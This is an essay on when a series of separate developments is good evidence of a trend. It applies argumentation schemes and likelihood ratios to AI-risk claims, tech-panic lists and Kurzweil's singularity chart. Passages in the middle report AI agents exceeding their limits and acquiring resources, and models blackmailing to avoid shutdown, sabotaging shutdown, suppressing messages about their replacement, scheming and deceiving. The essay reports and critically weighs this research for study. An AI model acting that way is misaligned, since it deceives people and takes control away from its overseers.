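# When a series of separate technical developments is good evidence of a trend

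## What a trend argument claims, and the steps it depends on

A trend argument lists separate developments, or cases, and concludes that they are moving in one direction and will continue to. Generals, investors and historians have long argued this way. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), both people who fear the technology and people who think the fear is overblown often do the same. A writer can describe every case accurately and still be wrong about the direction, because the conclusion also depends on premises that writers seldom state.

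In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, grouped together three cases involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In the preceding weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute had each disclosed that agents had exceeded their intended limits and acted on real computer systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) describes the three disclosures as a "concerning convergence of behaviors" and places them at Level 2 on IST's own scale of loss of control, which runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). It finds that in all three cases some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and some route to the internet existed.

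Three years earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had listed cases for the opposite purpose. In an essay for his firm, a16z, reported by Fortune (2023), he argued that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and that the alarm about AI is one more. He conceded that a panic does not prove the worry is unfounded. He went further on jobs, arguing that people have predicted for hundreds of years that machines would cause mass unemployment, "and yet, it never happens", so AI will not cause it either.

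### The form the two arguments share

Opposed as they are, both arguments fit one pattern:

1. These cases occurred, much as the writer describes them.
2. They are fairly chosen: the way they came to the writer's notice does not itself favour the conclusion.
3. They are instances of one thing.
4. They point the same way.
5. Whatever produced them persists.

Therefore more of the same will follow, or worse. In the sceptic's version, nothing will follow, just as nothing did before.

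Neither text spells all of this out. Andreessen comes closest in the passage on jobs, where he gives a reason to think the past pattern will persist. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new work. Support for his forecast therefore depends on whether this mechanism holds for AI, rather than on the list.

IST does not complete the full pattern. Its three cases share one warning sign, the unauthorised acquisition of resources, but this does not show that such cases are becoming more frequent. Three similar break-ins in one summer are compatible with a steady rate of break-ins. The comparisons with the past that IST reports from others are better evidence of a direction of change than the number of cases. Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents entered, said that this intrusion differed from earlier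 ones because an autonomous agent carried it out from start to finish. The AI Security Institute described its own finding as the first clear appearance of risks from autonomy and deception in a real-world setting without specific prompting. OpenAI reported that earlier models had met the same obstacle in their test environment and given up. OpenAI's comparison is the most useful of these because it compares different models' responses to the same obstacle. IST also leaves open whether the clustering of incidents at two companies is a coincidence or a sign that both have crossed some threshold of capability.

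People can agree about what happened and still dispute whether the cases are instances of one thing. *For the General Counsel*, from the law firm Lowenstein, examines the same three disclosures and concludes that they arose from materially different circumstances and control failures, and that lumping them together will lead to the wrong remedy. This is compatible with IST's three shared conditions, because events can share background conditions and still go wrong for different reasons. Whether the shared conditions or the different reasons matter more depends on what a reader wants to predict or prevent.

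Premises go unstated because audiences supply them without noticing. In *Argumentation Schemes and their Application in Argument Mining*, the logician Douglas Walton gives the example "Markley lives in California and says the weather is fine there." This persuades only someone who also assumes that people who live in a place are in a position to know its weather. A list of incidents persuades in the same way, because the reader assumes that the list is representative and that the causes of the incidents are still at work, and may never ask whether either is true.

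### Aristotle's two Persian kings

This form of argument is very old. In the *Rhetoric* (book II, chapter 20), Aristotle gives an example of a speech urging the Greeks to prepare for war and keep the king of Persia out of Egypt. The speaker argues that Darius and Xerxes each crossed the Aegean only after taking Egypt, so the present king will cross too if he takes it. The speech uses two cases to support a forecast and a policy, and the only justification Aristotle offers is that the future mostly resembles the past.

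ICAR's *Example*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation by the French linguist Christian Plantin, compares this to the way a court uses precedent. Two cases are too few to establish a mechanical law, but they are enough for people who know the field to suggest a response. That reading seems right, and it also shows the argument's weaknesses. The speech leaves out Cambyses, who conquered Egypt before either of the two kings and never crossed the Aegean. The speaker also doesn't explain why conquering Egypt would lead a king to do so. If the reason is ships and revenue, the forecast depends on whether the present king needs Egypt's ships, and a third or fourth ancient invasion would add little.

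How many cases an argument needs depends on how much the thing in question varies. One bird is enough to show how many wings a bird has, as ICAR observes, but one pigeon's weight is not enough to establish the average weight of pigeons. Large claims about history usually concern things that vary widely, so they need many cases. The French essayist Julien Benda complained in 1927 that the supposed laws of human evolution rested on too few historical examples, though Plantin notes that Benda supported this complaint with three examples.

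Aristotle also noticed that the order of presentation matters. A speaker who begins with examples needs many of them, whereas one who has already argued for the general claim needs only one, which then works like a witness. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca developed this idea in *The New Rhetoric*. They distinguish the example, which has to establish a rule and so must be beyond question, from the illustration, which makes an already accepted rule vivid and need only strike the imagination. Their best case comes from Descartes, who argued that works by a single hand are better than works by many. He starts with buildings and city plans, which his readers would have granted. These support his final claim, which readers would otherwise have found bizarre, that one person's reasoning comes nearer the truth than the knowledge in books.

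The same drift can happen with long lists of AI incidents or of foolish old alarms. Readers convinced by the first few cases treat the rest as illustrations and stop checking them, but still count them as evidence. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca add that speakers stretch their concepts to make cases fit, usually without anyone noticing. Speakers can stretch words such as "panic" and "escape" in this way, grouping unlike events together before anyone has argued that they are alike.

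A trend argument differs from both an argument by analogy and a regularly measured series. Aristotle contrasts past events with parallels that a speaker makes up, such as Socrates's remark that choosing officials by lot is like choosing athletes by lot. This analogy depends entirely on how alike the two things are. Socrates added a second parallel, a ship's steersman chosen by lot, but that did not turn the point into a trend. In a regularly measured series, such as monthly rainfall at one weather station, someone fixes the quantity, instrument and interval before the results come in, and records every month, whether dry or wet. This removes most doubts about how the points were selected and whether they measure the same thing, leaving mainly the question of whether the pattern will continue. Someone making a trend argument picks the points after seeing them, and usually has no common unit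 for comparing, say, a faked identity with a stolen password.

### Why such arguments are defeasible rather than fallacious

Modern argumentation theory sorts everyday reasoning into schemes, which are standard patterns of premises and conclusion. Each scheme has critical questions for finding its weak points. *A classification system for argumentation schemes* cites a database of about 660 arguments from newspapers, court cases and similar sources, in which five schemes, including argument from example, accounted for 61% of all occurrences.

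Walton groups arguments from example, analogy and precedent together as arguments based on cases. An argument from example generalises from particular cases, so a critic asks whether the cases are typical and whether special circumstances explain them. An argument from analogy concludes that what is true of one case is true of another because the two are similar. A critic asks whether they are similar in the respects that matter, and whether a third case, just as similar, came out differently. An argument from precedent adds a rule. If a court applied the rule in an earlier case and the new case is similar in relevant respects, the rule should apply again. A critic can respond that the new case is an exception. A slippery slope argument differs from all three because it needs a premise that each step leads to the next.

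An argument from sign starts with a finding and infers what it indicates. IST uses this kind of argument. It keeps a list of "indicators", behaviours that would be worrying if observed, and looks for "indications", documented evidence that they are occurring. Walton's *Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) gives two critical questions for such arguments: how strongly the sign correlates with what it signifies, and whether something else would better explain the sign.

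A trend argument borrows from all four. Its author generalises from the cases, applies the result to the next case, and often treats the cases as signs of some underlying condition. The argument is therefore open to all of their critical questions. Like them, it is also what Walton, Reed and Macagno, in *Argumentation Schemes*, call defeasible: a reasonable person may accept the conclusion for now, but must give it up if new information undermines it. Logic textbooks long classed many such patterns as fallacies, because the premises can be true and the conclusion false. The book's main example is argument from expert testimony, which was once a textbook fallacy even though no court could function without it. On this account, asking a critical question defeats the argument unless its proponent can answer. The speech about Egypt is a fair reason to prepare for war until a listener mentions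 Cambyses, and then the speaker must answer the objection.

The practical case for tolerating such arguments is that waiting for more evidence has drawbacks. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications*, defend the schemes as a way to reach a provisional conclusion when gathering more evidence would take time and money. The Greeks, for example, could hardly wait for more invasions to get a larger sample.

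Lumer, a philosopher at Siena, rejects this defence. He argues that Walton and his co-authors never systematically built their schemes to lead to true beliefs, and that many of the schemes remain fallacious by that standard. The objection has some merit because, although critical questions show where an argument might be weak, the answer to most of them is "to some extent", and the schemes give no way to decide how much such an answer should count.

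### How much a case should count

Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, propose to fill this gap by keeping the schemes and putting probability theory underneath them. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

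Bayes' rule then gives the effect on belief. In its simplest form it uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An example of argument from sign that goes back to Aristotle illustrates the rule. Fever makes people breathe fast, and this man is breathing fast, so he may have a fever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five patients in a doctor's waiting room has a fever, which makes the odds 1 to 4. Suppose also that 60% of feverish patients breathe fast, compared with 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, so the probability that a fast-breathing patient has a fever rises from 20% to about 43%.

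If the waiting room were at the top of four flights of stairs, perhaps 90% of feverish patients would arrive breathing fast, and so would 75% of the rest. The ratio would drop to 1.2, so although the doctor would see fast breathing more often, it would raise the probability of fever only from 20% to about 23%.

The two critical questions for signs match the two parts of the likelihood ratio. How strongly the sign goes with the condition determines the numerator, and what else could produce the sign determines the denominator. People arguing for a trend tend to focus on the numerator. Andreessen's claim about panics shows why the denominator matters too. If every important technology sets off a panic, whether it is dangerous or harmless, the likelihood ratio of a panic is 1, and the panic about AI is no evidence of danger. It is no evidence of safety either, which fits his own concession.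 A sceptic who wants to show more needs to know how often feared technologies turned out badly, which is a base rate and belongs in the odds before the evidence.

Several cases together can make a trend probable when no single case would. In a 1957 lecture quoted in Warnick's *The New Rhetoric's argument schemes*, Perelman compared converging indications to a piece of cloth, which is far stronger than any single thread in it. Three cases with a likelihood ratio of 2 each multiply to 8, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. But the ratio for the second case has to be estimated with the first already known, and the ratio for the third with both known. If one badly configured test environment produced all three incidents, the later two have ratios close to 1, and the three together are little stronger evidence than the first alone.

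When someone has compiled a list of cases, the evidence that goes into the ratio is that this person, searching in these places, found these cases. If thousands of people are looking for alarming incidents, or searching old newspapers for silly predictions, they will probably produce an impressive list whether or not the trend is real. The ratio for the whole list can then be close to 1 even though every case on it is true.

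## How the cases were chosen

How strongly a list of cases supports a trend depends on how its author searched for them. Suppose a new development has a 60% chance of looking ominous if the trend is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, since alarming things sometimes happen anyway. Each ominous case then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that someone names six developments in advance, such as the next six models a company releases, and all six look ominous. If the cases are independent, the ratios multiply to 3 to the sixth power, or 729. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 100 for the trend should now think it about 88% likely.

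Another writer goes through 200 past developments and presents six ominous ones. If the trend is real, about 120 of the 200 will be ominous. If it isn't, about 40 will be, and the chance of fewer than six is below one in a trillion. The writer could fill the list either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should keep the odds at 1 to 100, even if the six cases are the same as those on the first list.

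Most real searches fall in between. The table assumes that a writer presents six ominous cases whenever the pool contains at least six, and omits the rest.

| Developments searched | Chance of finding six if the trend is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 0.0064% | 729 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.64% | 99 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 20% | 5 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 |
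| 200 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 |

Picking six cases out of 20 hardly feels like cherry-picking, yet it already removes more than 99% of the ratio.

Evidence of this kind is filtered, so the reader sees only the part that favours one conclusion. Cherry-picking is deliberate filtering. Filtering can also be unintentional, because journalists report the striking failures, readers share the most striking reports, and an honest writer then collects the ones that are easiest to find. To judge the list, a reader needs to know what the writer would have published if the search had found little support for the conclusion.

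Researchers have occasionally measured how much the choice of cases affects a result. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team got a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions it had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions it had fixed beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o with a new set of 240 prompts, but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models. Both were very large, and susceptibility rose with model size. Correcting for selection therefore cut the original rate by more than two-thirds but did not rule out a trend.

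### What restores the weight

A writer can report the whole pool, including the developments that don't look ominous. In the example above, each of those has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half, so it halves the combined ratio. Six ominous developments out of ten give a combined ratio of 729 ÷ 16, or about 46, which is still strong evidence of a trend. The same six out of 20 give 729 ÷ 16,384, or about 1/22, which is evidence against a trend.

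When the pool is too large to print, a stated inclusion rule can partly replace it. Someone else can apply a rule such as "Every security incident that these five developers disclosed this year", and any missing case they find is a real fault. But the rule must not depend on the outcome. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 test scenarios for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the people in charge don't want. They ran four AI models through each candidate scenario and kept it only if at least one model schemed. That is a sensible way to find scenarios for studying what encourages scheming, and they state it openly. But it excludes every scenario in which no model schemed, so the share of the remaining scenarios in which a model schemes is not a base rate and doesn't measure how often AI agents scheme.

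Naming the next cases in advance is even stricter, because it also prevents the writer from deciding afterwards what counts as ominous. Scientists call this pre-registration. Few writers on AI know in advance which developments will matter, but someone who has already published a list can commit to a follow-up. IST placed three disclosures at Level 2 of its scale. It could say which developers' next safety reports it will read and what would count as Level 2 or Level 0. The new reports would then test the hypothesis suggested by the original three disclosures.

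### Lists of old panics

In his 2023 essay for *a16z*, Andreessen credits the history of technology panics to a website called Pessimists Archive. A guest essay in the Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, describes the site as a collection of old alarmist articles, mostly by journalists, about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel. The articles are included because they are amusing in hindsight, so the selection depends on the outcome. Public-health scientists warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people, and it did, so their warning isn't amusing and would be left out. Such an archive would be as easy to fill if half of all past alarms had been right as if one in a hundred had, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table.

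Some of the alarms on the list were also partly right. Andreessen's first example is electric lighting. In 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted in New York's overhead wires in front of a crowd. His death followed a series of similar accidents, and people demanded that the companies bury the wires. Andreessen grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he says that a panic inflates "what may be a legitimate concern". With those concessions, the list supports the claim that public alarm tends to exceed the harm, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect from AI.

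Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the think tank the Center for Data Innovation, chose their cases more carefully. They picked printed books, recorded sound and film because each has many uses, brought the public a new kind of content, and made content far cheaper to produce. AI that generates text, images and music fits the same description. These criteria don't depend on how the fears turned out, which is an improvement, but they limit what follows from the cases. The fears mostly concerned taste, morals and musicians' jobs. American newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. A run of false alarms about the moral effects of cheap entertainment is a reason to doubt the next alarm of that kind. Grady and Castro extend the lesson to the fear that AI could kill everyone,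 but that fear rests on the idea that machines might act against people's wishes, which novels and gramophones couldn't do.

James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses cases closer in scale. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* presents the alarm about AI as one more in a series of scares that all proved mistaken. His examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, claims from the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people, and a pundit's statement in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. By Lewis's figure, Covid-19 then killed seven million, so the pundit overestimated the deaths but was right that the world should worry about a pandemic. Lewis leaves nuclear war out of the series and treats it as the origin of later, imaginary fears. Yet he grants that it posed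 a real existential threat, and it is the only case he discusses in which people feared that a new technology could destroy civilisation.

He adds that dismantling arsenals has reduced the nuclear danger, which raises another problem of classification, because a harm that didn't arrive may have been prevented. The Y2K bug is the best-known example. Older software stored years as two digits, and programmers warned that it would fail when 1999 gave way to 2000. They spent more than a decade repairing it, governments spent billions, and a United Nations centre tracked the work worldwide. 1 January 2000 passed quietly, which was likely whether the danger was imaginary or it was real and the repairs worked. The quiet day is therefore weak evidence that Y2K was a false alarm, though sceptics often cite it as one for that reason. Better evidence would come from comparing organisations that made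 the repairs with similar ones that didn't.

Grady and Castro's own list includes a case like this. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from recording because it feared that records would destroy their livelihoods. The fear led to a settlement that dealt with part of the problem, in which the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro acknowledge that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks. This is in tension with their advice that legislators hold off on rules for generative AI until the panic has passed. If some old fears came to nothing because people acted on them, a list of those fears is no argument for waiting. Other cases on the list support their advice better. British censors banned gangster films in the early 1930s, but it would be hard to argue that the bans are why cinema didn't corrupt young people.

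No list of past warnings can include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to compile the list. Suppose ten earlier technologies had each carried a 10% risk of killing everyone. Humanity would have had about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. The survivors would see a record of ten apparently false warnings of extinction, exactly as they would if the technologies had been harmless. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their survival as evidence that the risks were low. The problem applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. Technologies capable of killing everyone would probably also have caused near misses and smaller catastrophes, which survivors can count.

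A proper count would settle much of this dispute. A contributor to an online forum for people concerned about global risks asked for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe, and suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile it. For each claim, it would record whether people building the technology had joined in the warning and whether the claim could have survived scrutiny at the time. The contributor had asked several people who work on AI safety and had not come across any such dataset. It would also need to record how large a harm each warning predicted and whether anyone acted on it. How researchers selected the warnings would matter more than which details they recorded. They would have to draw them from something compiled before anyone knew the outcome, such as every issue of certain medical and engineering journals from fixed years.

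The nearest thing to an attempt is a much smaller check by another contributor, who looked into trains, electricity, the Large Hadron Collider, Y2K and civilian nuclear power, and found no credible prediction that trains, electricity or nuclear power stations would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains drove passengers mad. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, claiming it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but leading physicists agreed that it was safe. By contrast, many of the people warning of extinction from AI are experts in the field. That is a fair reply to anyone who says people always predict the end of the world. But the five cases are ones that sceptics like to quote, so the check relies on their selection.

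A reader of the original request suggested a case that better supports the sceptics' view. In the early 2000s, some specialists warned that molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, could lead to an arms race or to runaway self-copying devices ("grey goo"). They expected the technology within about ten years and called for strict international control, but the engineering proved far too hard. This was a false alarm about a worldwide catastrophe, raised by people who knew the subject. It was false because the technology never arrived, so the case is relevant mainly to forecasts of how fast AI will advance and has little bearing on what very capable systems would do.

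### Ape language and AI scheming

Evidence of danger is filtered too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this complaint about research on AI scheming and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson's gorilla, Koko, learned more than 1,000 signs and seemed to invent combinations for new objects. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the researchers noted down the most impressive moments without asking how often such moments would occur by chance. Washoe's 132 signs can form more than 17,000 ordered pairs, and an animal that signs for years will produce some apt ones by chance.

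Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast who hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. Unlike the others, he set out to document every interaction between the animal and its trainers. After hours of watching the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. He also tested whether Nim produced the rest more or less at random until someone fed or tickled him. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange, with no grammar to it. After Terrace published these results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed. The earlier anecdotes could mislead without being invented, because they left out all the signing that nobody had thought worth writing down.

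Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming literature: it relies on anecdotes, it often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, its theory is weak, and it describes results in language they don't support. One anecdote concerns OpenAI's GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. As an example of poor controls, they cite a report that models "hack" at chess, which counted unexpected moves as possible hacking even though an unexpected move may just be a bad one. They also suggest that when a model in a frightening scenario wavers over conflicting instructions about whether to shut down, researchers check whether it wavers as much when the instructions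 conflict over which dessert to recommend.

Their own argument is open to a milder version of the first charge. They pick studies that illustrate each fault but don't count how many studies have it. They say that not every criticism applies to every paper, and they praise an experiment by Anthropic and others for its strong control condition. Some readers dropped those qualifications. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, took the paper to show that the tests are "effectively designed to grab headlines". Counts do exist for safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a systematic review in which four of nine safety benchmarks didn't define what they were measuring and eight had no human results for comparison.

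Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose own studies were among those criticised, welcomed the paper and accepted much of it. He argued that the evidence a study needs depends on its purpose. Controls are essential for measuring a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, because it is trivially easy to instruct a model into almost any behaviour. One sufficiently sophisticated performance can be enough to show its capability, meaning what it is able to do. In red-teaming, researchers deliberately try to make a model fail in order to refute a universal claim, such as that the model always follows its developer's rules, so a single failure is enough. Hubinger rejected the complaint about mentalistic language. He argued that papers would be much harder for lay readers to follow without it, and that if a model can be understood as playing a character, it makes sense to speak of that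 character's beliefs and desires. He also suggested that the early ape research might have been closer to the truth than its critics allow.

The dispute is sharpest over Anthropic's blackmail study, in which models read the emails of a fictional employee who planned to switch them off and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer that if a model tried to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane, and they kept removing options until the harmful one looked best. Summerfield and colleagues object that such a scenario shows little about how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Hubinger answers that Anthropic had always presented the study as a stress test.

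Hubinger is right about red-teaming. A single case of blackmail disproves the claim that a model never blackmails, however long researchers had to search for it. But this defence applies only to individual studies. Someone who infers from a series of such findings that models are becoming more dangerous is making a claim about frequency or direction, and the findings may show only that researchers have become more skilled or more numerous. To support the trend, researchers would have to search older and newer models equally hard, in the same way, and report every result.

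Better-controlled work has since weakened some of the evidence. One study had reported that models sabotage their own shutdown, even when the prompt tells them to allow it. According to Gupta and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also repeatedly scored the same set of answers from models trained in experiments on emergent misalignment, varying the automated judge and the cut-off. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two teams using different judges could therefore report a threefold rise from one generation of models to the next even if the models behaved the same way.

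The most thorough test came from the same institute as the chimpanzee paper. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) pre-registered their questions and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave a model a chance to do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 features independently. Six were strategic features, which should matter to a system pursuing its own ends, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and people's. The other six included the wording of general instructions and the amount of irrelevant text.

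At first the models hardly ever misbehaved, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust the scenarios until they did. Doing this carelessly leads to what the team calls circular analysis. Suppose researchers write a scenario that threatens a model, see no misbehaviour, and rework the details until some appears. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour declines. Because they had tuned the scenario to produce misbehaviour with the threat in place, almost any change would probably have lowered the rate, so the decline is weak evidence that the model was protecting itself. To avoid this problem, the team tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 features. The same caution applies to comparisons that start from the scenarios of Ruan and colleagues, who selected them with a long-term goal and a hint already in the prompt.

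Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the misbehaviour. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, raised the rate of misbehaviour fairly consistently. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence against the idea that models calculate consequences, although the researchers warn that their cues on this point were subtle. They tested models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and found no sign that strategic features mattered more in the more capable ones. The clearest trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's. The effect was especially large in recent Claude models. In transcripts from the scenario where it was strongest, the models had often held back an email they had orders to send and asked the user for clarification. The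 researchers had adjusted all the scenarios to bring out misbehaviour, and some models remarked that they were being tested, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

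## Whether unlike achievements can be put on one scale

A series of developments shows a trend only if some quantity rises or falls from one to the next, and many lists of milestones have no such quantity, even when the milestones were chosen fairly. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, another beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and in 2020 a program predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Nobody can tell from this list how much better the protein program was than the chess computer, or in what respect, since neither could do the other's job. One way to check whether a list shows a trend is to swap the dates. If the protein program had come in 1997 and the chess computer in 2020, writers could have told an equally good story of progress, from solving a puzzle in chemistry to outwitting the best human minds.

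Ranking cases on an ordinal scale, as IST's levels of loss of control do, is only enough to call one incident worse than another. Claims about pace, such as "twice as bad" or "getting worse faster", need an interval scale, on which every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that AI capability has no such scale, so nobody can say that it is improving exponentially or stalling. Benchmark scores put systems in roughly the right order, but *General capability* adds that a small step in a score can correspond to a very large change in what a system can do, or to almost none. On this view, a trend argument may be sound if it concludes only that the trend is upward, but one that gives a rate or a date needs a better unit.

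### Kurzweil's countdown

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to avoid this problem by measuring the time between achievements. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence and transform civilisation in about 2045, an event he called the Singularity. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events from the beginnings of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence that change has accelerated throughout history.

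Much of that line comes from arithmetic. If an event happened 100,000 years ago, and the next one on the list has happened too, at most 100,000 years can separate them. The gap can never exceed the age, so no point can lie above the diagonal on which the two are equal. Points seldom lie far below it either. If the next event is a fraction *r* as old as this one, then

gap = age × (1 − *r*)

Even when the next event is 90% as old, the gap is a tenth of the age, which puts the point one factor of ten below the diagonal on a chart that spans eight or more. Any list that thins out steadily with age will therefore give something close to a straight line:

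| Years before the present | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 70% |
| 300,000 | 200,000 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 70% |
| 30,000 | (end of list) | |

These points lie almost exactly on a line, and it makes no difference whether the events were inventions, volcanic eruptions or somebody's favourite fossils.

A list of events spaced 10,000 years apart over the past million years would form a flat line. It would need a hundred entries, with as many from the earliest 100,000 years as from the latest. Few people could write such a list, because they know and care more about recent times. A straight diagonal therefore shows that the entries thin out with age. This would happen if history had sped up or if records and interest fade, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

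Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) gives a list that someone might have drawn up in 1906: the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The gaps shrink much as they do in Kurzweil's chart, and the post's joke is that humanity would therefore transcend biology around 1945. It also objects that Kurzweil's chart counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one event. Listing them separately, about 15 years apart, would disrupt the trend line. The gaps therefore depend on what counts as one event, and the chart has no rule for deciding that.

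Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a plot, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present can't reach into the future. He said the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past. He added that a forecast would need an ordinary calendar axis and an analysis of whether the growth would reach a limit, and that he had done this work elsewhere for computing and communication.

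Kurzweil is right about the axis, but his point means that the chart can't be extended, so it can't predict the date of a future event. It seems to predict one because, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly explains in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a line on these axes always appears to accelerate towards the moment when someone draws it. The same chart made in 1800 would have put the Singularity in 1800. The forecast for 2045 therefore has to rest on Kurzweil's computing data, which at least have a unit of measurement.

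A more serious defence of the pattern came later. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed a list of milestones that Kurzweil had taken from Theodore Modis, which runs from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He converted each gap into a rate by dividing one year by it, and found that a very simple formula fitted the result:

events per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − calendar year)

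The fit had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently gave almost the same formula, with 2027 in place of 2029. Korotayev concludes that the acceleration is a real regularity in the history of life and society. He interprets 2029 as an inflection point after which the pace of change will slow, rather than a date when it will become infinitely fast.

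The reciprocal of the formula gives each gap as a little under half the time remaining until 2029. Each milestone is therefore about half as far from that year as the one before, as in the table above but with a different fraction. A high R² is also easy to get over such a wide range. If the ages are spread evenly over eight factors of ten, points that miss the line by a factor of two still give an R² of about 0.98. The agreement between 2027 and 2029 is less surprising because Modis and Panov both worked in the early 2000s, and fitting a list that thins out with age gives a date soon after the list was compiled. Fitting Korotayev's formula on logarithmic axes to the imaginary list from 1906 gives a singularity in about 1914 and a constant of about 2.2.

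Korotayev has one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster published a similar formula that closely described the growth of the world's population. This is evidence that population growth accelerated for a long time. The growth later slowed, as Korotayev's reading of the date would suggest. But the formula doesn't show that the origin of the galaxy and the decoding of DNA are comparable steps.

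### How METR converts tasks into hours

Researchers who compare AI systems have an advantage over historians, because they can give many systems the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the non-profit METR, proposed human working time as the common scale. The researchers had noticed that AI agents often had the knowledge needed for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The time human experts needed for a task also strongly predicted whether an AI model would succeed at it.

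METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, attempt them as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that limits the influence of one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the current suite has 228 tasks and that about four people typically attempted each one. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

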